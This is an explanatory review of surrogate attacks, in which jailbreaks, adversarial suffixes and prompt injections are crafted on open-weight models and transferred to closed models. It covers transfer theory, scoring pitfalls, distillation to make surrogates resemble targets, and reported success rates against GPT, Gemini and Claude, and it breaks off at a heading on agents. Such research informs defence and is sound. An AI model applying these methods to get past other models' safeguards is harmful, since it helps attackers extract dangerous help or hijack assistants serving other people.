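# Can open-weight models be used to attack closed frontier models?

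## What a surrogate attack is and what a closed model hides

An AI model such as a chatbot works by performing a very long calculation. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input (a question, a photograph) into an output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, inspect it and alter it. Others, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for their strongest systems, keep the weights on their own servers. Outsiders can use these closed models only through an app or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends inputs and receives outputs.

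A surrogate attack is a way around that barrier. The attacker crafts an input on an open-weight model, where everything is visible, and then sends the same input to the closed model. The open model is called the surrogate. If the input also works on the closed model, the attack is said to have transferred.

### What the weights give an attacker

Weights are valuable to an attacker mainly because they yield gradients. Suppose L(x) measures how far the model's output for an input x lies from the output the attacker wants. The gradient of L lists, for every number in the input, how fast L changes when that number changes slightly. For a small alteration δ,

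L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

so the gradient tells the attacker which small changes push the output the right way. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the whole list in about one pass forward and back through the model. Anyone who does not can only alter an input and watch what comes out. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take as many queries. Text is more awkward, since there is no such thing as a slightly altered word, and a gradient only hints at which substitution might help.

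The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries. Some attacks fall between the two. Taken literally, NIST's definition of white-box requires knowledge of the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. Researchers and NIST itself still describe access to open-weight models as white-box, because the weights are enough to compute gradients.

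Attackers can still carry out this kind of search when a model's gradient is hidden. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, divides black-box attacks by what the attacker works from: the model's numerical scores, its final decision alone, or a surrogate. Attackers who work from scores or decisions search by querying the target, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers. Attackers who use a surrogate search on that model instead, so the target's owner sees nothing until the finished input arrives.

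### Four conditions, and two ways to do without them

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe the threat in its simplest form: a malicious user prepares the exploit on an open-weight surrogate and immediately applies it to a closed system. They add that transfer is inconsistent and hard to predict, especially against heavily safety-trained models. For the route to work, four things must all hold:

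1. A stand-in exists that resembles the target in whatever respect the attack exploits.
2. The attack works on the stand-in.
3. The attack transfers to the closed model.
4. The input, and the answer it produces, get past whatever safeguards the provider has put around the model, such as separate classifiers that screen for harmful material.

An attack's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In an invented example, if an attack works on the surrogate for 90% of requests, transfers in 30% of those cases and gets past the filters in 20% of the remaining cases, it succeeds on 5.4% of requests. An experiment on a bare model behind an API could measure the 30% transfer rate quite accurately, but a reader who took that rate as the risk to a deployed product would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

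An attacker can also attack the closed model directly, without a surrogate or any model weights, by rewording a request until one version gets through. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review by a panel under Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The drawback for the attacker is that every failed attempt goes through the provider's systems, where the provider can notice a pattern, close the account or patch the weakness.

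Someone who wants help with a harmful task can also skip the closed model and use an open one. Further training on modest hardware can remove an open model's refusals, and a host's protections no longer apply once someone runs the weights on their own machines, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The open model will be somewhat weaker. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months on its general capability index since January 2026. The gap looks wider in cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on that measure, six to seven months behind closed models. The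 UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

For this kind of misuse, a surrogate attack gives the attacker only the capabilities that the closed model has and the open one doesn't yet have, currently a few months of progress. That may still be worth having if the newest capabilities are the dangerous ones. An open model can't replace the closed one when the closed model is itself the target, such as when an outsider wants a company's email assistant that runs on a closed model to leak a file. The outsider can still practice the attack on the closed model through their own account, but the provider can then see those attempts.

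### Where the method came from

Surrogate attacks began with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories. Papernot, Jha and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration against a remotely hosted neural network in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, final version 2017). They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company whose service automatically trained a classifier on them and returned only a label for each image they submitted. Starting from 150 digit images, they used MetaMind's labels to train a substitute network. They then altered 10,000 test digits to mislead the substitute and submitted them to MetaMind's model. It misclassified 84.24% of them, although people could still read the altered digits.

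The substitute was less accurate than the target, reading 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly against the target's 94.97%. When the researchers started instead with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67%, but the target still misread 78.72% of the altered images. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the method to services from Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs after only 800 queries.

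The setting helps explain these very high rates. The researchers had created the target models under their own accounts, and they counted any wrong label as a success. Even on simple digits, transfer depended heavily on the target. In their laboratory comparison, a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of altered digits, depending on the kind of model used to alter them, while a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%.

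In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested conditions closer to those of today's attacker. Their surrogates were networks that anyone could download, so they didn't need to train a substitute or query the target to build one. The target was Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They altered 100 photographs so that a group of public networks would label each one as a chosen wrong object, such as a sea lion instead of a pug. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 76% of the images, but only 18% received a label close to the chosen one. The researchers themselves judged which labels were irrelevant or close.

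The difference between 76% and 18% reflects the most durable lesson of the early work, which is that untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to make a model go wrong somehow, while a targeted attack has to make it go wrong in a way the attacker has picked. The other numbers are mainly of historical interest, because these classifiers had no training in refusal and, as far as the papers report, no filters in front of them. Zou and colleagues applied surrogate attacks to chatbots in 2023, using machine-optimised strings of text.

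### What attackers want from a language model

Experiments on current models measure three different goals, and results for one do not carry over automatically to another.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who looks for an input that gets the model to help with requests it has learned to refuse. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. For a jailbreak to succeed, the answer must also be accurate enough to use, since a reply that gets the chemistry wrong is useless to the attacker.

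In a typical prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model reading it for someone else follows them against that person's wishes. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The planted request can look harmless, such as "Forward this message", so training a model to refuse dangerous topics offers little protection. Researchers can often score the attack by checking whether the model took the requested action.

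Targeted adversarial images follow directly from the Clarifai experiment. The attacker alters a picture so slightly that people see nothing wrong with it, but a model that can read images describes it as something the attacker chose. The attacker also usually has no refusal to overcome, so these images test transfer itself more cleanly but are weaker evidence of whether someone could extract dangerous help.

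### How researchers score success

The usual measure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates normally give the share of goals the attacker achieved, however many attempts each goal took, and not the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests. A comparison of rates therefore requires checking what counted as success and how many tries the attacker had.

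The cheapest way to score jailbreak attempts is to search the responses for stock refusals, which costs nothing even for hundreds of thousands of responses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical rule. A response counts as a jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, does not open with a provider's block or error message, and contains none of 30 listed refusal phrases. Such a rule can misclassify a helpful answer that includes an apology as a refusal, and an unusually worded refusal as a jailbreak. It also does not measure whether the answer was useful.

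*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) made usefulness the test. Under its scoring instructions a judge, usually another language model, notes whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. With success set at anything above 0.5, a common choice, the two ratings must add up to at least seven out of ten. The same work found that earlier automated scoring greatly overstated jailbreaks, partly because the disguises that get a request past a model's training also tend to make the model worse at answering it.

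The two rules can give very different results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models. When requests were translated into little-used languages, the refusal-phrase rule counted 144 of 150 attempts (96.0%) as successes, while a usefulness judge counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The usefulness judge may not be reliable either. On another attack, it counted 37.3% of attempts as successes while a trained classifier counted none, and without human labels nobody can tell which was right.

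If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, the chance is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 392, the number of responses per request allowed in one well-known jailbreak study. By the same formula, the finding of about a 50% chance of success within ten attempts implies roughly 7% per attempt. This assumes independent attempts, but an attacker who learns from failures does not make independent attempts.

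Repetition alone can therefore be mistaken for a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and put each to Llama 2 7B 50 times, unaltered, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88%, though under a different judge. The 83% rate is partly explained by the fact that many of the requests were innocuous (one asked for tips on dating apps). Still, a transfer study that allows many tries should show that its attack succeeds more often than asking the target the plain question the same number of times.

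Errors by the judge do the most damage where real success is rare, as it may well be for attacks carried over to a well-defended closed model. If the true success rate is α, a judge that recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures will report, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and the judge recognizes 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes. The reported success rate is then 14%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are actually failures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may make this worse, since a string that confuses the model can produce a rambling, made-up answer of the kind automated judges tend to mark as harmful.

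## Why an attack on one model may work on another

Two companies' models have different weights and usually different sizes, and no number inside one corresponds to a particular number inside the other, so it isn't obvious why an input crafted on one should affect the other. Researchers have three main explanations for this transfer. Developers train their models on much of the same text, the models may come to represent that text in similar ways, and safety training may leave similar gaps in all of them.

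### Two networks that compute the same function

Altered pictures transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two research groups had tried and failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both pictures and text. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the difference depends on what the attack changes. Some attacks change the input itself, meaning the pixels or the words. Others change the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from the input on its way to an output.

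Their argument uses a very simple network. It turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then takes a weighted sum of that list, using weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the list differently, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix that mixes the numbers. Its readout weights are Qᵀw, which undoes the mixing:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including any altered input x + δ, so an attack on the input has the same effect on both.

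By contrast, an attack on the representation that adds δ to the stored list changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), and these differ for most choices of Q. Suppose the list has only two numbers. The first network stores (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. The second stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and outputs the second number, which is also 3. If an attacker adds 1 to the first number in each list, the first network's output rises to 4, but the second's stays at 3 because its list becomes (2, 3).

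Real representations have thousands of numbers, and nothing forces two networks to arrange them alike. Gupta and colleagues model this by making Q a random rotation or reflection. The attacker's most effective change of a given size points in the same direction as w. The transfer ratio R, which is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

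where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the change pushes the second network the wrong way. Its average size is

average |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for models with seven or eight billion weights, the average is about 0.0125, so just over 1% of the effect carries over. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion. They say the size of the effect falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by their own formula it falls only with the square root, while the chance of a large effect falls exponentially.

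### Tests on classifiers and language models

Their experiment with image classifiers comes close to the conditions of the proof. They trained ten copies of one classifier on the same small photographs, changing only the random starting point, until each reached about 95% accuracy. They then looked for a single alteration that would make the classifier put 20 pictures from one category into another category of their choice. Altering the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies they had not attacked, whereas altering numbers inside the network worked on the attacked copies and hardly at all on the others. A larger alteration was more effective on the attacked copies but transferred no better. Internal attacks did occasionally transfer at the first layer, perhaps because the copies' representations still differ little there.

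For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are strings of learned vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. They optimised soft prompts on eight open models, five times each, and tried each one on other models that use vectors of the same length. Most had no effect on those other models. They acknowledge that the soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were built for, which weakens the test.

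Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. They trained a small Llama 3 model further on three datasets to produce 13 versions, and many soft prompts made on one version worked just as well on another. They also compared the models' representations using cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two models' lists of numbers for the same text point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.9 for the 13 versions and below 0.05 for separately developed models. A second measure, which does not change when one model's representation is rotated, separated the two groups less cleanly and reached 0.99 for some pairs of separately developed models. This fits the theory, in which rotating a representation is enough to make an attack on it fail.

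Attacks on the input gave much less consistent results than the proof would suggest. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on pairs of open models that can also read images, then tried them on 14 other models without any images. The same suffix could work on every request with one model and on none with another. Suffixes tended to transfer better between models that shared an underlying language model, while the component that handles images made little difference.

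The proof cannot explain that spread. Gupta and colleagues defined its two networks to give the same output for every input, so every input attack transfers. They also note that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Separately trained models agree only roughly, and mainly on the ordinary inputs that their developers trained and tested them on, not on inputs as unusual as a gibberish suffix. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes the limited transfer of machine-made text to overfitting, meaning that the text exploits peculiarities of the source model's weights that the target does not share.

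*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the later version of the 2025 paper, calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism. The 2025 version said only that alignment is enough for representation attacks to transfer, and allowed that other properties might be enough too. The experiments described above support the more cautious wording, since the 13 Llama relatives had much more in common than their geometry.

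Outsiders cannot add vectors to a closed model's internal representation, so the theory matters to them mainly if pictures act like changes to that representation. Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures do, at least in models that pass each picture through their own converter before it reaches the language model.

### Measuring how alike two models are

The proof covers networks that compute the same function, but no two separately developed language models do. Angell and colleagues studied how transfer varies with the similarity between real models. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

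Their measure of similarity uses 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and they treated those lists as points in space. For every prompt they recorded which 100 other prompts lay nearest. They then checked how far two models' records agreed. If G is the set of all neighbour links for one model and G′ the set for the other, the similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

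or the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. In practice the researchers rarely saw a score above 0.5.

A high score means that two models group prompts in the same way, but their representations may still differ. Rotating a representation leaves all the distances unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation would score a perfect 1, even though attacks on their representations would not transfer. Grouping prompts in the same way could plausibly help a text attack, which enters through the input and does not need the representations to match.

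Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by the StrongREJECT judge's average score for ten answers. They counted the jailbreak as a success on the target if the best of ten answers scored above 0.5. They then calculated how often a jailbreak that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction 1.

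An attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more alike. Predictions were never weak for highly similar pairs, but they were also strong for some dissimilar pairs. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described this correlation between similarity and predictive strength as loose. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the same 70-billion-weight Llama. Six models form only 15 distinct pairs. The headline figure of 380 pairs counts each pair in both directions, although the researchers averaged the two.

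The study is better evidence of which jailbreaks are likely to transfer than of how many will, because the prediction score can be high even when transfer is rare. If only 1% of jailbreaks worked on the target, but those were the strongest ones on the source, the score would still be close to 1.

The published version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) also reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. The paper's explanation is that persona jailbreaks use ordinary language, which models represent in similar ways, while cipher jailbreaks rely on quirks of one model.

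### Making a surrogate more like its target

A correlation cannot show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards. They never sent the teacher a harmful request at this stage.

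They did this with three pairs of models, each from two different families:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

Similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs, but training one Llama model on another's answers hardly changed their similarity.

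Transfer from student to teacher increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for adversarial suffixes that the researchers optimised on the student. The gains were larger for the bigger models, and Angell said in the talk that some of the gains for the smaller models were marginal.

The experiment makes a causal link more plausible, but distillation changes more than one thing. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer of the network. Distillation can also change how the student refuses. After learning from Llama, the Qwen model began to refuse a well-known role-play jailbreak that had usually worked on it but was weak against Llama. Angell and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from this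 one example, but it raises the possibility that a distilled student becomes a better surrogate partly because it picks up some of the teacher's refusal habits, as well as its way of representing text. In the 2025 version, they wrote that the induced similarity "causally improves" transfer, whereas in the published abstract they wrote that increasing similarity "systematically increases" it.

All of the teachers were open models. The 2025 version says an attacker might use the method against a proprietary model behind an API, but the experiments did not include one, and the published abstract describes results from 20 open-weight models. The teachers were at most about two and a third times the size of their students, and the gap between a small open model and a closed frontier model could be much wider. An attacker would also have to collect tens of thousands of answers without triggering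 the provider's checks for bulk distillation. The experiments show that distillation can improve a surrogate, but they give no success rate for closed targets.

### Models from the same developer

Outsiders cannot calculate a neighbour score for a closed model, so researchers have instead looked at whether attacks transfer better between models from the same developer. Such models may share data, design and safety training. Google, for example, has released the open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI has released the open gpt-oss models alongside its closed models.

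*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) paired closed targets with chosen open stand-ins, such as Gemma 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that attacks worked better with these pairs than with random ones. This is only weak evidence that sharing a developer helps an attack carry over, because the stand-in for OpenAI's GPT-4o was MiniGPT-4, which is not an OpenAI model despite its name.

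Their results on open models are better evidence of whether related models have the same weaknesses. In one experiment, they crafted attacks separately for four language models from different families. The attacks worked on between 24.0% and 46.2% of requests, depending on the model, and for 75.0% of requests at least one of the four models failed. That last figure would have been 46.2% if the weaknesses had overlapped completely and about 82% if they had been statistically independent, so the result is much closer to independence.

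They ran a similar test on two sizes of the same version of LLaVA, an open model that reads images. Complete overlap would have given 34.3% and independence 45.3%, and the actual figure was 38.9%. The two LLaVA models therefore overlapped considerably more than the four unrelated ones did. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different attacks and different requests. The researchers also did not move an attack from one model to another, so the results concern only which requests are vulnerable.

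*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) measured transfer within developers more directly, using jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. An attack trained on the smaller gpt-oss model succeeded on 84.07% of requests with that model and on 71.06% with GPT-4o. When the attack's training model and its target came from different families, two of the rates were 43.19% and 45.28%. Those two targets were open models, however, so the gap could partly reflect which targets are easier to attack. The study also trained an attack on a mixture of models:

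| Closed target | Attack trained on the same developer's open model | Attack trained on a mixture of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.10% | 79.03% |
| GPT-4o | 71.06% | 74.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.76% | 79.66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.23% | 77.78% |

The mixture did better on all four, so an attack does not need to specialise in one developer's models to transfer well. These rates don't measure how well a single finished prompt transfers, because the target's replies can influence later messages in an attack with several messages.

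How well an attack transfers may depend as much on the target's own resistance as on how closely the target is related to the surrogate. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts optimised on surrogates against many models and found the lowest transfer rates on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Average rates were 29.5% to 36.3% for three OpenAI models and 36.2% to 47.5% for three Gemini models. Google's open Gemma 3 models had similar rates to its closed ones, at 32.4% to 43.1%. Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. The rate was 47.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. *JailBound* also compared two sets of prompts and found that the set optimised more aggressively on the surrogate transferred less well to every target. This is consistent with the overfitting that Lin and colleagues describe.

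### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can also give the same answers while relying on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested how far this happens with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The study examined whether researchers can use open models to explain closed ones, and it did not test attacks. But a surrogate attack depends on the two models responding similarly when the input changes, and the study measured something close to that.

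Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They first recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes or no. Then they removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far the leaning shifted. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. An r² of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

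The median r² between open and closed models was 0.669 for their answers but only 0.404 for the effects of removing a sentence. Across all pairs, the figures were 0.718 and 0.451. The second figure dropped to 0.168 when single words were removed instead of sentences. Machine-optimised text attacks often change small pieces of text, so the single-word result is probably the most relevant to them. For the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof, which give identical outputs for every input, all these values would be 1.

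Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers combined the questions. If two models both usually answer correctly, their leanings will agree to some extent because both separate the yes questions from the no questions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose true answer was yes, agreement on answers fell to 0.498, against 0.428 for the effects of removing a sentence. For the no questions, the figures were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models got right, agreement on answers was lower than agreement on effects, at 0.214 against 0.559 for yes and 0.197 against 0.508 for no. The study therefore shows that matching answers are poor evidence that two models will react the same way to a changed input, but it does not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

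The open models' internal representations could be examined, and they showed a similar mix of likeness and difference. Removing a sentence shifted each model's representation, and the size of the shift was mostly consistent across models, with a median r² of 0.843. How closely the shift lined up with each model's own yes-or-no direction was much less consistent, with a median r² of 0.201.

A surrogate can also match its target better on some inputs than on others. When Qwen 2.5 14B relied heavily on one sentence for its answer, it identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. For the remaining questions, it did so 47% of the time. Chance would give 29%.

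The study has two important gaps for anyone interested in attacks on the newest systems. In all its tasks, models chose from a few fixed answers, so it did not cover refusals or long replies. It also left out Claude and the GPT-5 family, because their APIs do not return the probabilities that the method needs.

### Data, representations or safety training

Shared training data is the hardest of the three explanations to test on its own, because developers seldom reveal what they trained on. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with ten classifiers show that sharing data and design can be enough for pixel attacks to transfer, even when the networks' internal representations differ. Angell and colleagues found that language models from the same family tend to be more alike, but these models may share design and safety training as well as data. Their distillation experiment raised transfer without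 repeating either model's original training, but the student learned from text the teacher had written, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of data from that of representations.

The case for shared representations is stronger, since similarity both predicted transfer and rose alongside it during distillation. But a listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a model's representations of ordinary prompts barely change when it learns to refuse harmful requests. The versions before and after that training would look almost identical on the neighbour score, yet respond to harmful requests in completely different ways. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, which makes it more striking that the correlation appears at all. He added that the researchers did not yet know the underlying mechanism.

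The listener's example suggests that safety training is part of the explanation. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in several open models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal representation. Removing this direction suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction helps predict when a suffix will transfer, while similarity between the prompts is only a weak predictor. If many developers' safety training makes refusal depend on the same kind of direction, an input that suppresses it in one model may also suppress it in another.

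In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery identified the internal change that one type of jailbreak produces in a model and used it to make other, quite different types less effective against the same model. Different jailbreaks may therefore exploit a common weakness, although this does not show that every model has the same one.

A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. Two models with similar data and representations are likely to interpret an input in the same way. Whether the target then refuses depends on its own safety training, which would help explain why the same prompts can have quite different success rates on models from different companies. The combination also fits the persona result, since models may interpret a role-play request similarly and their safety training may have similar weaknesses against it.

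How well attacks transfer in the future depends partly on which explanation matters more. The platonic representation hypothesis holds that models trained in different ways represent the world more similarly as they improve. If that is right, and if shared representations are the main cause of transfer, better open models could become better surrogates even when their developers have no connection to the target's developer. The tight correlation among Angell and colleagues' larger models is some evidence for this, but it comes from only 15 pairings. Chlenski and colleagues' results also call for caution, because models whose answers largely agreed still differed in how they responded to changes in the text. If safety training matters more, a developer could reduce transfer by making its model refuse in a way that open models do not share, even as the models' other abilities converge.

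## Experiments with text prompts crafted on open models

Many of the transfer rates so far come from pairs of open models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) was the first well-known test of machine-made text on closed chatbots, and it reported success against products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of mostly meaningless text added to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes had to make the open models Vicuna and Guanaco start their answers by agreeing to help. Each one had to work on 25 different requests, so that it might also work on other requests and models.

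### The 2023 suffixes

Zou and colleagues then tested 388 new requests on five closed models. They sent each request without a suffix, with single suffixes, and with four suffixes in turn, counting the last as a success if any of the four worked.

| Closed target | Plain request | Best suffix made on Vicuna | Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
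| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The paper's headline rates are mostly those in the last column. Each single suffix in the table worked on fewer than half of the requests on every model. A longer suffix, also one of the four, worked on 79.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, but 24.2% on GPT-4 and 14.4% on PaLM-2. For GPT-4, the paper's text gives 53.6% where its results table gives 46.9%, and it does not explain the difference. PaLM-2 had more chances to fail than the other models because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them worked. With four suffixes, that allowed up to 32 attempts per request.

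GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the plain requests, so the four suffixes added about 39 percentage points to its rate. Almost all of the success on the other models came from the suffixes. A response counted as a success if it was a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request, even if it was incorrect. This test left room for human judgement.

One of the researchers also reworded by hand the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked. The paper does not report testing the reworded requests without a suffix, so it is unclear how much the suffix contributed.

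Zou and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the high rates on OpenAI's models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and earlier work on images had shown that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copy. Angell and colleagues' later distillation experiments also suggest this explanation.

The 2023 numbers only partly fit this explanation. The best suffix made on Vicuna alone did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and only slightly better than on Google's PaLM-2, although PaLM-2's extra answers inflate its figure. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which a link between Vicuna and ChatGPT can't explain. The researchers proposed a better test, distilling other closed models in the same way to see whether attacks on those models improved. One of their charts shows a partial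 version of this test, in which suffixes made on open models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. But that average can't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their example prompts to stop working. They also noticed that the attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on the older GPT-3.5, and far less often on Claude 2 than on the older Claude 1.

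### Later tests of suffixes

Meade, Patel and Reddy challenged the claim of universality in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Results depended heavily on how developers had trained a model to refuse. Models trained on human preferences between answers resisted even suffixes optimised directly on them. Models trained only on example answers were much easier to attack, and suffixes optimised on them also worked on new kinds of harmful request. Vicuna was trained in this second way, so success on Vicuna is weak evidence that an attack will work on models with stronger safety training.

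Their finding about inconsistent transfer has held up better than their finding about resistance to direct attack. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, used a stronger search method and succeeded on every test request against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model Meta had trained on human preferences. They had full access to the model and made a separate suffix for each request.

In a harder transfer test, they made one suffix on Vicuna 7B and sent it to four closed models. It worked on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8% with GPT-4 Turbo, 6% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% with Gemini 2 Flash. A suffix made with the 2023 method worked on 30%, 0%, 4% and 0% for the same models. The better search more than doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but raised it by only 2 to 8 percentage points on the other three.

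Those low rates are based on very few answers. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests a test set of 50 requests, so 8% would be four requests and 4% would be two. The test set also included the 25 requests that Xu and colleagues had used to make the suffix, so the rates for entirely new requests could be lower. But their scoring was fairly strict. A phrase filter removed refusals, GPT-4 Turbo checked the remaining answers for harmful content, and a person confirmed the result.

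GPT-3.5 stands out in both studies, and both used Vicuna as a surrogate. This might be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, or equally because GPT-3.5 was the oldest and least protected of OpenAI's models. A surrogate with no connection to ChatGPT would help separate the two explanations, but neither study reports results for such a surrogate on its own.

### Suffixes against current agents

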